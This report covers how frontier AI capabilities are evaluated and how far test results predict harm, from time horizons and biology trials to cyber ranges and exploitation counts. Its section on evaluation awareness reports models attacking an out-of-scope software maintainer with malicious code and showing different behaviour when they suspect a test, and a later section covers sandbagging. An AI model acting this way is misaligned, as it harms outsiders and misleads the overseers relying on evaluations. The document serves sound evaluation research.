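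METR tries to separate poor elicitation from a real lack of ability by choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures on a small practice set of tasks, then running the model on a larger, separate set. Outside evaluators rarely have long to do this, while customers may spend months discovering what a model can do. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests itself. It relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

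### Saturation and the 16-hour limit

Even excellent elicitation can't find the limit of a model's abilities if the test is too easy. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. The result is good evidence of what Astra can do, but it doesn't show how much harder a target would have to be for Astra to fail.

METR's time horizon has run into the same problem. To calculate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

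probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

A model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take to do a task, not how long the model takes. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, probably because too few of those tasks are long. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more.

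To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, evaluators need tasks that it often fails. Otherwise they have to extend the curve beyond their data, where one result can make a large difference. With a slope of 1, a model that passes seven of ten 16-hour tasks has an estimated horizon of 37 hours. If it passes eight, the estimate is 64 hours.

The human times are also uncertain. A March analysis by METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in them might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though its results are consistent with anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference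 between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so when the estimate is 20 hours, the true horizon could be about 9 or 46 hours.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Together, these findings make the trend more trustworthy than any single horizon, and a regulator should be wary of a rule that treats a model as safe because its horizon is below 20 hours.

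By June, METR could no longer establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities through testing alone. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

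METR had harder tasks by November, including some that it estimated would take people far longer than those in its original collection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that gains continued on tasks that a computer can check automatically. In METR's original plot, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months.

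Models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are more informative than a near-perfect score on an easy test because they show where the models are weak. But the staff had to rely on their own opinion of whether an evaluation was useful, and the models might do better with more guidance.

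The new tasks may not stay useful for long. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a horizon of 25 hours would become 100 hours in eight months. Measuring human times on 50 tasks of 100 hours each, with two people attempting each task, would take 10,000 hours of skilled work, or about five years for one full-time employee. METR could hire many people at once, but keeping up would still cost evaluators much more.

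### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR researchers later compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability. According to a November summary in METR's *Notes*, recent models were getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait.

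Whether a model can recognise a test matters most for alignment tests. A model that recognises one may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good result could be falsely reassuring. In a capability test, the model may still do its best, so its awareness weakens a negative result only if it makes the model try less hard.

AISI investigated the problem after the July incident and published the results in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, the researchers returned to the run in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a real software project. They summarised Mythos 5's work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code and let it continue from there. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to its actions, so it could not harm anyone.

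The researchers then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when they asked it directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

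Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question. Still, evaluators cannot infer what a model will do from what it says in an interview.

The other experiment used 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked outsiders instead.

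| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The two zeros are hard to interpret, for different reasons. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if an attack had been easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope, but it and the other newer Anthropic models showed much more awareness that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement since Mythos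 5 comes from better alignment and how much from awareness of being tested.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. If it attacked because it thought nobody real was involved, the 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also described its targets in July as simulated, when they were real. The researchers sensibly advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

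They could count only the awareness that models expressed in words. Anthropic has looked for unspoken awareness with tools that examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools connected awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a reader can't tell from the 43% figure alone whether to trust the audit less, or by how much.

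More realistic tests would help, but realism can conflict with safety. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but evaluators must then rely on simulations, which a model may notice aren't real.

### How far sandbagging weakens a failure

Researchers have seen sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in experiments. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that some models lowered their scores on an arithmetic test after reading that a good result would have consequences they might want to avoid. These experiments show that models can sandbag, but not that they often do so in real assessments of dangerous capabilities.

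The best evidence from a real assessment weighs against sandbagging, though it is now more than a year old. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning during pre-release tests, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. The review also found many cases of cheating, which is mild evidence against sandbagging because a model that cheats is usually trying to raise its score.

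The possibility of sandbagging makes a negative result weaker evidence that an ability is absent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before a test, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model has it and makes a proper effort, the test has a 90% chance of revealing it. If a capable model would always make that effort, a failed test reduces the probability that the ability is present from 20% to 2.4%. If a capable model would sandbag one time in ten, a failed test reduces the probability to 4.5%, and if it would do so half the time, to 12%.

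A model's failure on a test is some evidence that it lacks the capability, but that evidence weakens as sandbagging becomes more likely. Repeating the same test doesn't solve the problem, since a model that hides an ability once may hide it every time. Evaluators need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its results on related tasks. Written reasoning is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and outsiders cannot always see it. For example, when ARC Prize used OpenAI's memory features, it could not read the reasoning that Astra carried from one request to the next.

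### Precaution and the cost of false alarms

Developers can allow for hidden ability by acting before a model reaches the level they fear. Part of this safety margin has to cover progress between tests. Horizons that double every four months grow about 2.8 times in six months, so a developer that tests twice a year and fears a 90-hour horizon would need to act at about 32 hours. It would need a further margin for weak elicitation, which Astra's two scores suggest could be large. An approximate margin is better than treating a measured score as the model's true limit, even though nobody can calculate the right size exactly.

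Independent elicitation can reduce the margin a developer needs. If two teams use different methods and each has an independent 70% chance of finding an ability that is present, there is a 91% chance that at least one finds it. A second team adds much less if both use the same harness and prompts. A regulator should give most weight to the best valid result, because averaging it with a weaker team's failure would understate what the model can do.

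Evaluators should also repeat their tests after release, as new tools appear. If a later test reveals a dangerous ability in a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access. The developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it should require a larger safety margin before publishing them.

If a test can't rule out a dangerous ability, the developer can apply safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Two months later, OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the system as having reached its High threshold for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

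Some of these precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. Filters on biology questions can block legitimate research, and restrictions on hacking can keep useful tools from people who defend hospital networks. Whether a precaution is justified depends on how much it costs and how much harm it would prevent, as well as on the probability of danger. If safeguards would prevent $2 billion of expected harm from a model that has a dangerous ability, and there is a 5% chance that the model has one, the safeguards are worth $100 million on average. That would easily justify filters that cost $20 million, but not a delay that cost $1 billion, unless the delay prevented far more harm or the evidence of danger became much stronger.

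These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has a reliable probability for most of the dangers involved. But the difference in cost is a good reason to start with targeted, reversible measures when a test is inconclusive. A long halt or permanent ban should require more than an evaluator's inability to prove that a capability is absent, unless the possible harm is extreme and no cheaper measure would contain it.

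Saturation makes false alarms more frequent. Once every new model does well on the available tests, a developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out danger will have to add them every time, even for models that pose little risk, so it also needs a rule for when to relax them. One reasonable rule would be to relax them if the model repeatedly fails at a step essential to causing the harm, on a test it is far from saturating, after an independent team has seriously tried to help it succeed.

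## Whether test results predict harm in the world

A test can at best show what a model can do on the tester's tasks. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what equipment and patience they have, and what defences they meet. A high score can therefore overstate a danger, or understate it if attackers find uses nobody tested.

Evaluators have four kinds of evidence. They run from the furthest from real harm to the closest:

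- question sets, which test whether a model can answer written problems, such as why an experiment failed
- simulated tasks, in which the model has to act, for example by breaking into an imitation company network
- controlled trials, in which researchers compare people who have a model with people who don't
- field data, which record what attackers and defenders have actually done

### What a virology test measures

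A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on AI benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can solve problems in laboratory work. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. This is strong evidence that o3 knew a great deal about failed experiments, but much weaker evidence that it could help a beginner make a virus. Experts wrote the questions in technical language. A beginner would first have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer made sense, and then do the work by hand.

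### Novices with AI at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues examined part of that gap. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments various computer-based tasks, some with several AI models to consult and some with only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87.

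| Group | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |

The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices also did not make full use of the models. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% with AI, while a model alone scored 49.2%.

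AI gave no advantage on one long virology design task, for which every participant received the key published paper. Participants without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the models' usual benefit comes from finding the right material. The result is less reliable because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

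*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial in a real laboratory. All 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

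Both groups worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures and nobody to ask. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a stand-in virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

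Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also grew the cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

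The result was weak partly because the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and partly because of how participants used them. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, which is a case of weak elicitation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows beginners what to do with their hands.

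### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The result does not show that AI had no effect. The data fit a true ratio of 2.62, which would mean AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, but they also fit a ratio of 0.24, which would mean AI cut the rate to under 2%.

The results do not fit the large effect that many people expected. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, or about 21 of the 77 people in that group. Only four did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40%.

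Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An assessor can use these figures to work out how much to change their mind. Suppose the assessor began by thinking that "no effect" and "AI triples the odds" were equally likely. The trial would find no significant difference about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, and 27% of the time if AI tripled the odds. The trial found no significant difference, so the probability of a tripling falls from 50% to 22%. The same calculation for a doubling lowers its probability from 50% to only 40%.

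The trial also covered only part of the danger. The researchers supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or carry a project from start to finish. The trial included no experts, so it can't show whether a model could replace a scarce specialist, which is the criterion in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

Above all, the trial tested models from mid-2025. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Anthropic's exercises in November 2026 used a far newer model, Mythos 5.2. But graders estimated how much time it saved, without comparing against a second group working without it, so those exercises are not a substitute for a new trial.

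### A simulated break-in with 32 steps

Simulations come closer to real harm in computer security than in biology, because a model can carry out an attack on software by itself. The UK's AISI uses cyber ranges, which are controlled networks that simulate real systems. One of them, The Last Ones (Folkerts et al., 2026), imitates a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which include finding a way in, stealing passwords and moving from one computer to another.

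AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on this range ten times. The model completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack three times, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which test one skill at a time. The Decoder reported that no model could solve challenges at that level before April 2025.

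The range is a harder test because errors build up over a long attack. If a model succeeded at each step 95% of the time, it would complete all 32 steps in 19% of attempts (0.95³²). At 98% a step, it would complete them in 52%. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that succeeds about half the time, with little warning from tests of single skills.

In their estimate of cyber harm, Anterola and colleagues used a higher figure for the same model, six completions in ten, apparently from a different set of runs. Ten runs are too few to show that the success rate had changed, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%.

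The simulation's biggest omission is a defender. If a company's security staff had a 3% chance of catching the intruder at each step, a technically perfect attack would go unnoticed only 38% of the time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, partly because models may soon reach top scores on ranges without them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one way to build such tests, using attacking and defending agents that both run on Claude Opus 4.6. When nobody defended the two simulated networks, the attacker took over both.

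A range also contains an attack route that its designers know will work, while a well-run company may have none. But real networks can be easier to break into in other ways. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had already begun. An attacker could do the same at a company that has only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

Completing the range is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack. But the completion rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed against real companies, so analysts should not use it directly in an expected-harm formula.

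### Twice as many flaws, and how many attacks

Publicly reported software flaws normally receive a number in a shared catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The ability to find flaws has carried over from tests to real software.

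The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% during 2026, so when the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 674 of 48,150 flaws and 1,403 of 100,222. VulnCheck's actual count for 2026 was 1,363 by mid-November.

The true increase was probably smaller, because the share was higher in 2025. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the share at 1.9% for the first half of 2025. If that share held all year, attackers exploited about 915 flaws in 2025, and the 2026 figure was already 49% higher with seven weeks of the year left. Similarly, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.

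Much of the rise may be recent. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If VulnCheck counted the same way in November, attackers began exploiting another 868 in the next four and a half months, or about 193 a month. Some of that increase could come from VulnCheck recording older cases late.

The 1.4% is also hard to interpret. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period, including older flaws, by the number published in that period. The share is lower if older flaws are excluded. CyberScoop reported that attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or 1%. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide the two counts because the number of published flaws has risen partly as a result of more organisations being able to issue catalogue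 numbers.

Attackers also take time to exploit published flaws. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Zero Day Clock had counted 57,883 published flaws by the end of August, so roughly 42% of the year's total was less than 80 days old in mid-November. Attackers may still exploit many of those newer flaws.

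None of these figures measures harm directly. One exploited flaw may affect a single company or thousands, and the lists do not record whether the attackers used AI. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%. This is close to the rate for all flaws, so there is no sign yet that flaws found with AI are more dangerous than others.

Precautions may have limited the rise in exploitation, which has been modest. Developers have restricted some of their models' strongest hacking abilities to selected users, and defenders have used AI to find and repair flaws. Garrity, who calls the impact so far "real but modest", leans towards the sceptical view that warnings about models such as Mythos Preview were exaggerated. But if the precautions did limit exploitation, it would be a mistake to drop them because exploitation is low.

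### Trials that take longer than releases

Field data arrive late because attackers have to act first. Results from a careful trial also come late, because models change while it runs. According to METR's account, written by a co-author of the laboratory trial, four frontier models came out during the trial's eight weeks. A team of four had spent more than a year on the project, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

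If METR's time horizon for software tasks doubled every four months, it would have grown sixteenfold in the 16 months between that session and December 2026. Models' skill at guiding a beginner through laboratory work may not have improved as fast, but we can't assume it has stayed the same.

METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The trials would show how well the quick tests predict what people can do with AI. For example, if a later trial found a clear benefit from AI, evaluators could check how much higher its models had scored on question sets than those in earlier trials, and use that gap to judge the next release.

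Skilled staff are harder to find than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology questions, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. The proposal also works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, so it does not suit models whose weights anyone can download.

### How far each result should move a decision

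A good score on a biology question set should now have little effect on a threshold decision, because almost every new frontier model scores well. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could seriously help a novice, and that 95% of models with this ability would pass the test, as would 90% of models without it. A pass raises the probability only to 21%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. Such a test is mainly useful for clearing weak models with little effort and sending the rest on to better tests.

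Completing a cyber range should count for much more under a threshold based on what a model can do than under one based on added harm. If the threshold covers automated attacks on ordinary company networks, a few full completions should be enough to require stronger safeguards, provided the range resembles those networks. Under a threshold based on added harm, the same result should only prompt a closer look at defenders and attackers.

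A controlled trial should carry the most weight in judging whether a model helps people, and a positive result should carry more weight than a negative one. If Hong and colleagues had found a significant benefit, the assessor who put the chance of a tripling of the odds at 50% would have had to raise it to about 94%. Their actual result lowers it to 22%, and only for the models they tested. This is a good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 were transforming what novices could do, but not to remove safeguards from a model released in late 2026.

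The forecasters' answers give a rough idea of what such results imply for actual harm. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold difference in success rates would only roughly double their original estimate, because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

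These are opinions about an event with no good historical record, and most of the same people had just overestimated how well novices would do. But even the lower estimates matter because the harm would be so large. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise in its annual probability from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths in a single year, which would justify considerable spending on safeguards. Those safeguards take months to build, so a developer should have them ready before trial results show they are needed.

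Regulators should use field data mainly to correct the other estimates. If the number of exploited flaws keeps rising at the pace of late 2026, regulators should lower the level of hacking ability that triggers safeguards, even if no new model has scored higher on a test. If exploitation levels off while models with similar abilities become freely available, regulators would have grounds to raise that level.

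## Whether dangerous capabilities can be tracked apart from general ability

A laboratory trial is expensive and covers only one kind of danger and one generation of models. Regulators could skip most work of this kind if dangerous abilities always rose with general ability, because they could use a single general score to judge how dangerous a model was in biology, hacking and everything else. But if the abilities can diverge, a model with an ordinary general score might be exceptionally good at hacking, and each danger needs its own test.

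### How one score emerges from many tests

Researchers look for a common ability by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and checking how much of the variation a single number can reproduce. The usual method is principal component analysis. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied it to 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

1. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
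2. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They found the set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This set is the first principal component.
4. They used each model's weighted total as its general score.

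The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which developers had not yet trained to hold a conversation. For 12 unrelated benchmarks, it would account for about 8%.

These percentages provide less independent evidence of a single underlying ability than they appear to. If every pair of 12 benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + 11r)/12 of the variance. The average correlation between the chat models' benchmarks was 0.675, which gives 70.2%, almost exactly the published figure. The component therefore mostly reflects the fact that models good at one test tend to be good at the others.

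Ren and colleagues then compared the general score with three multiple-choice tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or hack computers. They reversed the scoring so that a higher mark meant a safer model. The table undoes this reversal, so a positive number means that more capable models answered more questions correctly.

| Knowledge test | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
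|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

For comparison, the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 0.82. In 2024, a model's general score predicted its hazardous knowledge about as well as one maths exam predicts another, and training compute predicted it just as well. Neither predicted whether a model's safeguards would hold against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around them. Resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly as general ability rose.

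Part of the agreement may come from skill at taking tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology test, where random guessing would score 25%. A model that had learned such tricks would do better across multiple-choice benchmarks without knowing any more biology.

Later analyses with more recent models also found a strong common factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks and found strong positive correlations. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that the first component accounted for about half the variance in the data behind its capability index, and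 that every benchmark had a positive weight.

Epoch AI also found a weaker second component. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but worse at vision and very hard mathematics. Claude models scored highest and several OpenAI models lowest. The component was borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

### Two explanations for the same correlation

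Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce these results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them at the same time.

A regulator could rely on a general score in the deep world, but in the contingent world only while developers kept the same priorities. A government laboratory that spent its whole budget on virology could then produce a dangerous model with a mediocre general score. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and suggests testing models on something unusual that could not have been in their training data. Scores that still followed the general component would favour the deep explanation.

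The correlations also come from models that differ enormously. Ren and colleagues studied models with between half a billion and well over a hundred billion parameters, and almost any test would rank the smallest and largest the same way. Models released years apart will rank similarly on nearly everything. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, which include a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.68 for pairs from different fields such as mathematics and coding.

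Threshold decisions usually concern models with similar general ability. Suppose the correlation between general ability and a biology score is 0.88 across all models, but the latest models have only a quarter of the full spread in general ability. If biology scores scatter equally around the trend at all levels of general ability, the correlation among the latest models is only about 0.42. A general score could separate a 2026 model from a 2023 model very well but still be a poor guide to which of two 2026 models is better at virology.

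Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026 whose weights anyone can download, did well on general benchmarks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AISI jointly tested it on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and it did not take full control of the target in any of them. The most capable hacking models took full control in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

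The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which is plausible but unproven. A White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If that is true, K3 may have learned general skills from Fable's ordinary answers but seen few working attacks, because Anthropic's safeguards try to block them.

### Biological models with no general score

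Specific capabilities are most clearly separate from general ability in specialized models. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but can't write an email. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and it can score or generate genetic code. Neither model could be tested on the benchmarks in a capability index, so a monitoring system built on such an index would give them no score.

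Evo 2's developers worried about misuse, so they trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. They treated it as potentially dangerous without asking how intelligent it was, which strongly supports tracking at least some dangers separately from general ability.

A novice would probably gain little from such a model alone, because its user has to know what to ask for, judge the output and do the laboratory work. The danger grows if a general model can operate the specialised one for the novice.

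### Leaving hazardous text out of training

Developers can also try to deliberately separate dangerous capabilities from general ability. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for some models, and for others they first removed documents related to biological threats.

Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which was fewer than one in ten. In a milder version, for the last part of training, a small language model read the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This screening added less than 1% to the training computation.

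The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that stops a model from comparing the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps. Developers more often add safeguards after training, but earlier studies had undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly weakened one of these safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

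Hazardous knowledge can be separated from general ability, at least in small models. Each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train by the usual formula, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. The attack used only about 34 chip-hours, and a determined group could use many more.

The separation largely disappeared when the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use it about as well as the others. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material, helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. That is less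 reassuring for novices, who may not know what to search for or which results to trust.

Evaluators who test a filtered model should therefore give it a search tool. An attacker would care about what the model can do with the documents at hand, and a closed-book test would measure only what it remembers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot AI tried something similar with a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company noticed hacking skill rising steadily as this training grew. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both before publishing the weights.

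The company measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code the model chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports three scores. If Moonshot did not also cut K3's hacking skills, these scores fill three of the four cells below.

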